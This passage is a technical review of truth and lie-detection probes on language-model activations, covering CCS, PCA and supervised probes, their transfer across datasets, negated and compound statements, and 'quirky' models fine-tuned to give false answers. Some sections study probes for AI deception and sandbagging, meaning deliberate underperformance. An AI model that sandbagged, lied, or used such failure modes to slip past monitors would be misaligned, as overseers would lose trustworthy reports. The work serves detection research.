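A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them. A simple example shows how this is possible when probes trained on single datasets transfer badly. Suppose a model has three axes:

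- On the common axis, truth contributes ±1 in both dataset A and dataset B.
- On the second axis, truth contributes ±3 in A. In B, this axis varies with a standard deviation of 3 for reasons unrelated to truth.
- On the third axis, the roles of A and B are reversed.

If these are differences within contrast pairs and the labels are balanced, training a probe on A does not favor the common axis. Both axes on which truth varies predict the labels perfectly, and the second is three times as strong.

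| Training data | Method | Direction | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Difference in means or PCA | (1, 3, 0) | 100% | 54% |
| A and B | PCA | (0.35, 1, 1) | 87% | 87% |
| A and B | Logistic regression | (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 100% |

A common direction exists and is perfectly accurate on both datasets, although the first row looks like evidence against one. Logistic regression finds this direction once the training data include B, because the labels then show that the other two axes are unreliable.

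When PCA is run on both datasets together, it does not find the axis they have in common. It adds up the two dataset-specific axes, and the resulting direction is 76° from the common axis but still 87% accurate on each dataset. Roger's joint CCS probe may have combined narrow directions in the same way.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a similar situation with supervised probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on role-played deception and tested them on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. They computed 100 principal components from the role-play data and searched for a small subset on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer.

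| Supervised probe | Insider trading report (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, selected components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test task, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The selected subsets contained about 15 components. The probe's weights still came only from role-play, so the original probe had failed because of the direction it learned. But the search used labels from the test task to select the components, so this improvement requires such labels.

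In this experiment, choosing the same number of PCA components by highest variance worked much worse on both tasks, so high variance did not indicate which components would transfer. A more promising approach, which requires no labels from the test task, was to have a language model describe the texts at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would generalise. The 19 components with the best ratings raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the insider trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

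### Comparing the directions of two probes

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) directly compared the directions of supervised probes trained on different question-answering tasks. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only when their directions were aligned. The researchers conclude that models represent truthfulness differently depending on the kind of reasoning a task requires. However, a similarity just below 0.5 is far from orthogonal, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

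Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure, because it gives equal weight to dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. They use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead:

cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*),

where *u* and *v* are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because the first axis dominates the scores of both.

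In the experiments, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Probes for definitional and empirical truth were almost unrelated by ordinary cosine, yet a probe for one transferred to the other with an AUROC of 0.99.

The numerator, *u*ᵀΣ*v*, is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the Mahalanobis similarity is the correlation between those scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain ranks its statements almost perfectly, so another probe succeeds there to the extent that its scores agree with the first probe's, which makes the close fit less surprising. The measure explains transfer but cannot predict it for unlabelled questions, because one of the two probes must be trained on labels from the test domain.

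### Directions of intermediate generality

Ying and colleagues propose that models contain truth directions at many levels of generality, from universal to domain-specific. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. To test it, they trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process, much as Roger had done with CCS. The first five directions were all accurate across domains. After also removing directions shared by only some of the domains, they trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

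In another test, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, such as logical truth, and trained new probes on the information that remained. The new probes were still accurate on their own domains but transferred only to some of the others. A domain can therefore have directions of its own even if a probe trained on it before the erasure transfers widely. Their analysis of the overlaps gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

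This can explain why probes transfer well among the five kinds of truth even though Azizian and colleagues found near-orthogonal directions. It also makes the idea of a single truth direction less useful for unsupervised methods. If a dataset contains truth directions at several levels of generality, nothing in CCS or PCA favors the most general one.

### When all the datasets share a format

Good transfer between topics shows that a probe has found more than a quirk of one dataset. For example, a probe that only recognised film vocabulary would fail on news articles. But a probe that detected any feature that matches truth in every dataset would produce the same high values throughout the matrix, and datasets with a common format are more likely to share such a feature. In all ten datasets that Burns and colleagues used, exactly one of two proposed answers is right. The right answer is usually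 also the more natural continuation of the prompt, so a probe that detected natural continuations could transfer among all ten.

Clymer and colleagues found a case like this with supervised fine-tuning. After training on Python programming tasks, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. Such transfer doesn't show that a model has learned in general which response follows an instruction, because models that transferred similarly well chose disobedient responses when the prompt included an offer of $100 for disobeying. Across all 69 shifts they tested, accuracy after transfer correlated at 0.7 with the accuracy of always picking the less surprising response. Testing more topics would not have exposed the problem, because good answers to ordinary questions are usually the less surprising ones.

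Poor transfer between formats is just as hard to interpret, because the three groups that mishajw found differ in difficulty and number of answers per question as well as in format. Putting the same questions into all three formats would separate these explanations. Ying and colleagues' data come closer to this. Four of their five kinds of truth use the same frame, in which the user asks for a fact and the assistant states one. The ethical claims use a different frame, and probes still transferred to and from them, so the shared frame cannot explain all of the successful transfer.

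Datasets where truth and likelihood diverge are more informative. mishajw tested all the probes on TruthfulQA, where many false answers sound likely. Of the probes that had recovered more than 80% of accuracy elsewhere, 94.6% detected more than a statement's likelihood, although many did worse than a well-designed prompt. In the discussion of the post, mishajw was less confident that TruthfulQA can separate what is true from what people believe.

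## Transfer to negated and compound statements

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses whether it is true, but almost all the words stay the same and judging it requires the same facts. Features that usually accompany truth in affirmative statements stop doing so. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true, although Paris and Japan are not closely associated and few people would write the sentence. Negation therefore helps to show whether a probe has found truth or only one of these features.

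### Probes that fail on "not"

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and the supervised method of Azaria and Mitchell on negated statements. The supervised method trains a small neural network, instead of a linear probe, on labelled statements about several topics, including companies and scientific facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it on the 60-layer LLaMA-30B. They left one topic out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, first with the original statements and then with negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." In a second round, they also trained it on the affirmative statements on the test topic and negated statements on the other topic. The table shows accuracy in percent.

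| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training data | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81 | 37 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 60 |
| 56 | 82 | 37 | 57 | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| 60 | 83 | 41 | 53 | 72 | 56 | 57 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Five of the six probes scored below that in the first round. A probe that scores 37% tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Accuracy stayed low even after the probes had trained on the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in sentences like those in the training data.

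Each CCS contrast pair consisted of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of being true of 0.97, and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", so it classified nearly every affirmative statement as true.

Normalisation is supposed to prevent this, and Levinstein and Herrmann had also divided the activations by their standard deviations. But these steps only give the two groups the same averages and spreads, and a nonlinear probe can still tell the groups apart. The probes that gave these results were neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units. Other set-ups gave similarly poor accuracy, so a linear probe might not have found truth either, but it could hardly have failed in this way.

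### Consistency with the wrong property

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that logical consistency cannot single out truth. The probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1. Suppose a probe gives each affirmative statement the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and gives the negated statement the probability that the affirmative one is false or not commonly believed. This probe is perfectly consistent, but it does not measure truth. Checking all the axioms of probability would exclude some such properties but leave many others.

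This example requires the probe to treat affirmative and negated sentences differently. If it gave a high probability only to sentences that are both true and commonly believed, an obscure fact and its negation would both get a low probability, and the consistency loss would penalise that. A probe for majority opinion could avoid that penalty on questions where one side has a clear majority. Farquhar and colleagues later generalised the argument in their theorems about the CCS loss.

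### Different axes for different statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements in *The Geometry of Truth*, with a fixed template for each dataset. The statements covered the locations of cities, translations from Spanish and comparisons of numbers, and the first two topics also had negated versions. They studied the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To decide where to read the hidden states, they replaced individual activations with those from a prompt whose last statement was true instead of false. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, changed whether the model labelled it "TRUE" or "FALSE".

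When Marks and Tegmark applied PCA to one dataset at a time, true and false statements separated clearly along the first two principal components in the two larger models. The design of the data helped. For example, they used only numbers between 51 and 99, because with a wider range the leading components mostly reflected the size of the numbers. When they took activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the components sometimes grouped sentences by that word, such as all those ending in "China". The plots therefore show that truth can stand out when little else varies.

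The axis that separates true from false also differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to that for "smaller than" statements, while in the largest model the two shared a direction. The smallest model grouped these statements by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axes for statements about cities and their negations were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular somewhat later, and finally aligned.

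Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features could produce this pattern. One is truth, which separates true from false statements in the same direction in both datasets. The other is "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The axes point in opposite directions if association is much more salient than truth, are closer to perpendicular if both are salient, and align if truth is much more salient.

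### When true statements are unlikely text

The likelihood of a text is another feature that changes its relation to truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B considers "France" the most probable country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that the model assigns to a statement:

| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
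|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A probe that detects likely text would look like an excellent truth probe on the affirmative sets but would mostly be wrong on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark checked this by training supervised probes on passages unrelated to factual truth that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on affirmative translations but worse than chance where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated.

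High accuracy on negated statements is therefore evidence against a probe detecting only likelihood. It does not show that the probe distinguishes truth from common belief, because the statements are uncontroversial.

### One direction for truth and one for polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failures with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true statements from false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. The other also separates them, but reverses for negated statements. They found this structure in several models, including LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem method recovers the same subspace.

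Suppose the general direction contributes ±2 along the horizontal axis and the polarity-dependent direction contributes ±3 along the vertical axis. A supervised difference-in-means probe trained on the first two statements below has the direction (2, 3).

| Statement | True? | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (2, 3) | 13 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | (−2, −3) | −13 |
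| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | (2, −3) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−2, 3) | 5 |

The probe separates the affirmative statements perfectly (AUROC 1) but gets both negated ones wrong (AUROC 0), even though the horizontal axis separates true from false across all four statements.

In general, if the two contributions are ±*a* and ±*b*, a true negated statement scores *a*² − *b*². The probe inverts when *b* is larger than *a*. The angle θ between the truth axes of affirmative and negated statements satisfies

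cos θ = (*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²).

The axes are nearly opposite when *b* is much larger than *a*, perpendicular when the two are equal, and nearly aligned when *a* is much larger. Marks and Tegmark saw these three arrangements in successive layers.

Mathematically, the polarity-dependent feature is an exclusive or of truth and negation, like the combinations of features that Marks studied in LLaMA-2-13B. In the table, the vertical coordinate is 3 whenever the sentence mentions Paris with France and −3 whenever it mentions Paris with Japan. The feature could therefore be the association between the two names, which the model can compute without taking "not" into account, rather than an arbitrary by-product.

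Training on affirmative and negated statements together removes the problem in this example. The average true state is then (2, 0) and the average false state is (−2, 0), so difference in means finds the general direction. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved transfer, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about translations.

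Even a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements could be a sum of narrower features, such as one for truth in English and another for truth in French. Bürger acknowledges that the experiments cannot rule this out.

### Which contrast pairs cancel the polarity direction

The choice of contrast pairs can decide whether an unsupervised probe inverts. Suppose each pair consists of a statement and its negation. The pair about Paris and France has hidden states (2, 3) and (−2, 3), and their difference is (4, 0). For the pair about Paris and Japan, the difference is (−4, 0). The vertical coordinate cancels in both pairs, so the PCA probe finds the general truth direction even though the vertical direction has more variance in the individual hidden states. The consistency loss also steers CCS away from the vertical direction.

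Pairing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan" has the opposite effect. Their difference is (4, 6), and the PCA probe finds the same direction as the supervised probe, which inverts on negated statements. Yes-no pairs resemble the safer design because both texts contain the same question, so any association between its words cancels, which doesn't happen when the pair consists of two rival answers.

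The example also shows how the nonlinear CCS probes of Levinstein and Herrmann could have detected "not" after normalisation. The two coordinates have the same sign in every affirmative statement and opposite signs in every negated one. Both groups average (0, 0) and have the same spread along each axis, but a neural network can still tell them apart by comparing the signs.

Marks and Tegmark trained linear CCS probes on pairs that cancel the unwanted feature. They paired statements about cities with their negations, and "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements. On the two larger models, CCS transferred about as accurately on average as supervised logistic regression and difference in means. All three methods exceeded 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations after training only on number comparisons. So CCS can find a direction that transfers between topics when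 its pairs isolate truth and the model represents truth clearly.

This result may differ from Levinstein and Herrmann's because the two experiments used different models, layers, tokens, probes and statements. The CCS objective is unlikely to be the only cause, since Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes also did poorly on negated statements, even when some of the training examples were negated.

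### Similar accuracy, different effects on the model

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions influence the model's answers. They asked the model whether a Spanish translation was true, then shifted the activations at the end of the statement along a probe's direction. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it made the model label false translations as true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

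| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
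| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The three probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the smaller model the difference-in-means direction had a much stronger effect on the model's verdict than the other two. A direction can therefore classify statements accurately without being the one that changes the verdict most. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression may tilt its direction away from truth to cancel interference from another feature. Difference in means trained on the unrelated likely and unlikely texts was a poor truth probe, yet it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, so accuracy does not reliably predict the effect.

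Bürger and colleagues compared CCS with a supervised classifier that takes both truth directions into account, using 52 realistic scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produces a lie or an honest answer. In an early version of the results, their classifier reached 95%, supervised logistic regression 79% and CCS 73%, with an uncertainty of 12 percentage points for CCS and 2 for the new classifier. The final figure for the new classifier is 93.8%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of working without labels, because the new classifier also corrects for polarity.

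### Layers and model size

Poulis and colleagues tested supervised probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but on negated statements their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. An experimenter who chose layer 7 could not have detected this failure from the results on affirmative statements.

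The two-dimensional account fits this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. If these shares correspond to *b*² and *a*², and the two directions are perpendicular, cos θ is about −0.58, so the truth axes for affirmative and negated statements are about 126° apart. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, the shares were about equal, at 33% each, and the angle would be 90°. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing at which truth has not yet separated from polarity.

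Depth cannot explain all the failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes inverted in the last layers of LLaMA-30B. The model also matters. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of supervised probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

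| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures come from inconsistent representations in weaker models rather than from the probing methods. The trend partly supports this, but an AUROC just above 0.5 is barely better than chance. The Paris example also shows that a probe trained only on affirmative statements can invert even when the model has a perfectly general truth direction.

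### How much wording alone explains

A probe might also succeed because a statement's wording reveals whether it is true. *How High Is 0.6?* tests this by training classifiers on short sequences of letters and words, without any activations. These classifiers were close to chance within most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but reached 97% and 99% on the two sets of number comparisons. A probe trained and tested on one of those two sets therefore shows little about how the model represents truth.

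Transfer is a stricter test. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the wording classifiers and Marks and Tegmark's supervised difference-in-means probes.

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |

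Wording does not explain the success in the first two rows. The second row is the stronger evidence because it also rules out likelihood as an explanation. A probe for likelihood could do very well in the first row, but it would do far worse than chance on negated translations, where likely statements are mostly false.

Marks and Tegmark found that transfer improves with model size on average, but the probe in the third row, trained only on affirmative statements about cities, did much worse in the largest model. It scored 37%, close to the wording classifier's 35%. The wording classifier scored low because the negated dataset repeats every city-country pair with the opposite label, so the classifier mislabels any pair it has memorised. A simpler linear classifier, which memorised less, scored 47%. The similarity between the probe's score and the wording classifier's does not show that the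 probe relied on wording, since it may have failed for a different reason, such as a strong association feature.

### "And", "or" and counting

Compound statements require the model to combine the truth values of their parts. Bao and colleagues trained supervised probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe transferred to both kinds of compound statement, though they did better with "and" on three of the six topics.

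These results don't show that the probes detected the truth of the whole sentence. A probe whose score was just the number of true parts would have an AUROC of 1 on each dataset, even though it ignored the difference between "and" and "or". True "and" statements would score 2 and false ones 0 or 1, while true "or" statements would score 1 or 2 and false ones 0. A better test would include both kinds of statement and apply the same threshold to them, because a statement with one true part and one false part should be false with "and" but true with "or".

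Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Marks and Tegmark made each part of their "and" statements true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, so that half of the statements are true. A probe that detects only whether the second part is true would be right whenever that part is false (29% of the time) and whenever both parts are true (50%), so it would reach 79% accuracy while ignoring the first part.

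Burns and colleagues propose using compound statements to find the sign of a CCS direction. This doesn't work if the probe's score depends only on how many parts of a statement are true, because the "and" and "or" versions then get the same score.

Statements that require counting are harder for the probes. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A supervised probe trained on these two-city lists was almost perfect on them but had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. Even when probes were trained on the same kind of list they were tested on, AUROC fell from about 1 with two cities to 0.8 with three. The model can avoid counting on two-city lists by checking whether both cities are in the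 country.

Truth was also less salient in lists of five cities. In layer 25, the supervised truth direction accounted for 1% of the variance among these lists, compared with 17% among simple city statements and 29% among those joined by "and". The strongest direction perpendicular to it accounted for 43% of the variance among the lists, so PCA on individual activations would miss truth in such data.

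## Tests where context or training leads the model to say false things

Burns and colleagues developed CCS for cases where a model's output is wrong but its activations contain the right answer. Most transfer tests don't specifically encourage the model to give false answers. Other experiments do, through a misleading prompt, fine-tuning or a reward for deception.

### A prompt that begins with absurd answers

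The first such test put seven questions with absurd answers before the usual prompts, such as that life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer the next question wrongly, even if it could have answered correctly.

The prefix clearly lowered the accuracy of direct answers in only one of the six models, UnifiedQA. The table gives that model's accuracy in percent.

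| Method | Usual prompt | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS, encoder | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| CCS, decoder | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| PCA probe, encoder | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| Supervised logistic regression, encoder | 89.8 | 90.1 |

CCS was unaffected in the encoder, which reads the text, but lost 7.5 points in the decoder, which produces the answer. This was almost as much as the direct answers lost. Burns and colleagues conclude that hidden states further from the output are more robust. They had chosen the encoder for UnifiedQA without using labels, because CCS generally reached a lower loss there. But the same rule led them to choose the decoder for another model, T0, so choosing by loss does not reliably pick the layers furthest from the output.

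A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd one may have lowered accuracy only because the text was unfamiliar. Burns and colleagues also looked at the words UnifiedQA considered most likely after a film review. "Positive" and "negative" ranked highest without the prefix, but adding it moved irrelevant words ahead of them, including many numbers, which also appear in the prefix. They see this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. However, a number is an irrelevant answer to a question about a film rather than a false one, so this is a weak test of whether CCS can find the truth when a model gives false answers.

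The other models don't show a general advantage for CCS either. On DeBERTa, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS by 3.1 points and that of the direct answers by only 0.8. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up, but they suggested doing so as a good stress test.

### Models that make Bob's mistakes

Mallen and colleagues built such a set-up with their "quirky" models. The first version, from December 2023, covered only addition. The revised version has 12 datasets and 96 models, made by fine-tuning eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models learn to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contains the name Bob. Bob's rules include:

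- Arithmetic: the first digit of the result should be one higher than it really is, so "3 + 29 = 42" is true.
- Geography: a city is in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than 0.
- Books: a person wrote a book if the first name matches the author's.
- Reviews: a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

Because of these rules, Bob and Alice often agree, so his answers are not simply the opposite of hers. The researchers train a probe on Alice's prompts and test it on Bob's. In the hardest version, they train only on Alice's easy questions and test on Bob's hard ones, such as those with larger numbers or less populous cities.

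The main measure is the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

(probe's AUROC for Bob − model's AUROC for Bob) / (model's AUROC for Alice − model's AUROC for Bob).

On hard questions, the model's own output had an average AUROC of about 0.87 for Alice and 0.53 for Bob, measured against the correct answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 on Bob's questions, measured the same way, would therefore recover half of the gap (0.17 of 0.34).

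The table gives the recovered share in percent. The last column leaves out the largest base model.

| Probe | All of Alice's questions to all of Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (supervised) | 81 | 68 |
| Difference in means (supervised) | 76 | 68 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (supervised) | 89 | 76 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs (supervised) | 85 | 71 |
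| CCS | 66 | 53 |
| PCA probe | 66 | 54 |

CCS and the PCA probe recovered more than half of the gap even on hard questions (an AUROC of about 0.71). This is much better evidence than the test with the absurd prefix, because these models systematically give false answers. But supervised probes on the same contrast pairs did considerably better, so CCS and PCA missed information available to a linear probe.

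Results also varied between datasets. When the test included all of Bob's questions, CCS recovered 94% of the gap on reviews and 89% on addition, but only about half on hemispheres and on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at 113. On state and provincial capitals, the figure was −559% because the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the gap used as the denominator was close to zero. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROCs before calculating the overall share.

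### Middle layers and predictable failures

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two nearly always match on those prompts. They differ on Bob's prompts. There, probes in middle layers mostly continued to follow the correct answer, but supervised probes in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer.

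Mallen and colleagues choose a layer without using Bob's prompts. They take the earliest layer that reaches 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing on Alice's questions. If the best AUROC is 0.90, which is 0.40 above guessing, they take the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88.

CCS and the PCA probe rarely switched to Bob's answers in any layer. Their AUROC on Bob's hard questions was closely related to their AUROC on Alice's easy ones, so a few labelled easy questions could indicate whether such a probe is likely to work. Good results on Alice's questions predicted good results on Bob's less reliably for supervised probes. However, CCS and the PCA probe often did poorly even on Alice's questions.

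The first version also included the reverse test, which trained probes to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. On Alice's prompts, the model itself gave Alice's answers, but these probes still tended to give Bob's, though less clearly. The models therefore seem to represent what Bob would say even when his name is absent. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' expectation that a model may represent the beliefs of several characters at once, any of which an unsupervised probe might find.

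Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unreliable answers without determining the right ones. They fitted a normal distribution to a probe's scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for each new question deviated from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 for CCS, 0.91 for PCA and 0.94 for supervised logistic regression. The detector did worst on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it responded to more than his name.

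### More training data made the unsupervised probes worse

Since CCS and PCA need no labels, Mallen and colleagues could also train them on Bob's prompts and on hard questions. But training on all the data lowered the share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions from 53% to 16% for CCS and from 54% to 37% for PCA. The researchers conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised", and that their strength is that they tend to find directions that work in both contexts.

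The names may have the same effect as "Banana" and "Shed" in the earlier experiments. When half of the prompts name Bob, normalisation does not remove the combination of name and label. If a probe finds this combination, it sorts the questions by name instead of by truth.

The first version's results on addition fit this explanation. After training on all the data, CCS had an AUROC of 0.53 on Bob's hard questions and PCA had 0.57. A probe that had found Bob's answers should have scored well below 0.5, because the models' own output for Bob's sums had an AUROC of 0.26 in the revised version. Results near chance suggest a feature unrelated to either person's answers, unless opposite results in different models cancelled out in the averages. Normalising Alice's and Bob's prompts separately would test this.

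Varying the wording of the prompts caused a similar failure. The table shows the percentage of the gap that probes recovered on Mistral-7B when they were again trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. In the last column, the varied texts are all placed in the same template, which ends with "Is the statement factually correct?"

| Probe | One wording | Varied wordings | Varied wordings in a common frame |
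|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (supervised) | 87 | 83 | 65 |
| CCS | 67 | −1 | 52 |
| PCA probe | 59 | 6 | 64 |
| CCS trained on all the data | 23 | −5 | 39 |
| PCA probe trained on all the data | 35 | −5 | 67 |

With varied wordings, the supervised probe still recovered most of the gap, while CCS and PCA recovered almost none of it. The common frame restored most of CCS and PCA's performance. It also let the PCA probe train on all the data without doing worse, so mixed training data does not always hurt the probe. The frame also includes an explicit question about factual correctness, which may have made truth more salient.

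### Requiring paraphrases to agree

If wording distracts a probe, one remedy is to require the probe to give all paraphrases of a statement similar scores. EleutherAI included this requirement in VINC-S, its successor to CCS. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Variance and negative covariance are the confidence and consistency terms of the PCA objective. The invariance term penalises score differences between paraphrases, and the supervision term rewards separation between labelled true and false examples. For any choice of weights on these terms, the best direction is the top eigenvector of a single matrix, so the method needs no random starts.

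VINC-S averages the activations over each statement's paraphrases before computing the confidence and consistency terms. If truth contributes a variance of 4 and wording a variance of 9, PCA without averaging would find the wording direction. Averaging over three paraphrases, if the effect of wording is independent in each, reduces the wording variance to 3, so PCA would find the truth direction instead. The invariance penalty further lowers the wording direction's score.

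This doesn't help against a distractor that remains after paraphrasing. A left-wing statement is still left-wing when reworded, and Bob's rule for arithmetic gives the same answer however the prompt presents the sum.

The invariance term helped at most slightly on the quirky models. The supervision term helped somewhat, but no more than the confidence term, which needs no labels. EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful, but still considers paraphrases worth revisiting with more capable models, which may represent a statement's meaning more independently of its wording.

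### When context should change the answer

In the quirky models, a probe should ignore the name in the prompt, but other context is legitimate evidence. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more likely after a description of children playing in water. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how CCS and other probes respond to such context.

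The researchers used picture descriptions from SNLI and school science questions from EntailmentBank. One of the questions is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt can start with a premise, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", labeled correct or incorrect. A proposed answer follows, such as December or June, which is labeled correct in one text of the contrast pair and incorrect in the other. The researchers trained probes either on prompts without premises or on prompts with premises labeled correct.

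The table gives the average probability that CCS assigned to the proposed answer or description on Llama-2-7B, using the layer with the highest accuracy.

| Dataset and training prompts | Supporting premise, "correct" | Supporting premise, "incorrect" | No premise | Contradicting premise, "incorrect" | Contradicting premise, "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
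| EntailmentBank, without premises | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| SNLI, without premises | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Relevant premises moved the probabilities in the right direction in every row, even for probes trained without premises. Training with premises made the effect much larger.

The second column shows what happens when the prompt labels a supporting premise as incorrect. Schouten and colleagues distinguish two possible responses. If the model accepts the label, the premise should no longer support the answer, but if it relies on its own assessment of the premise, the label should make no difference.

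The results are almost the opposite of what a probe for the model's own knowledge should give. The premises in EntailmentBank are general facts that the model may have learned, yet calling them incorrect lowered the probability from 0.86 to 0.56, so the prompt's label largely overrode any such knowledge. In SNLI, the model is given only the prompt and not the picture it describes, yet the same change lowered the probability by only 0.05. The probe may respond mainly to how similar the two descriptions of the picture are, whether or not the prompt calls the first one correct.

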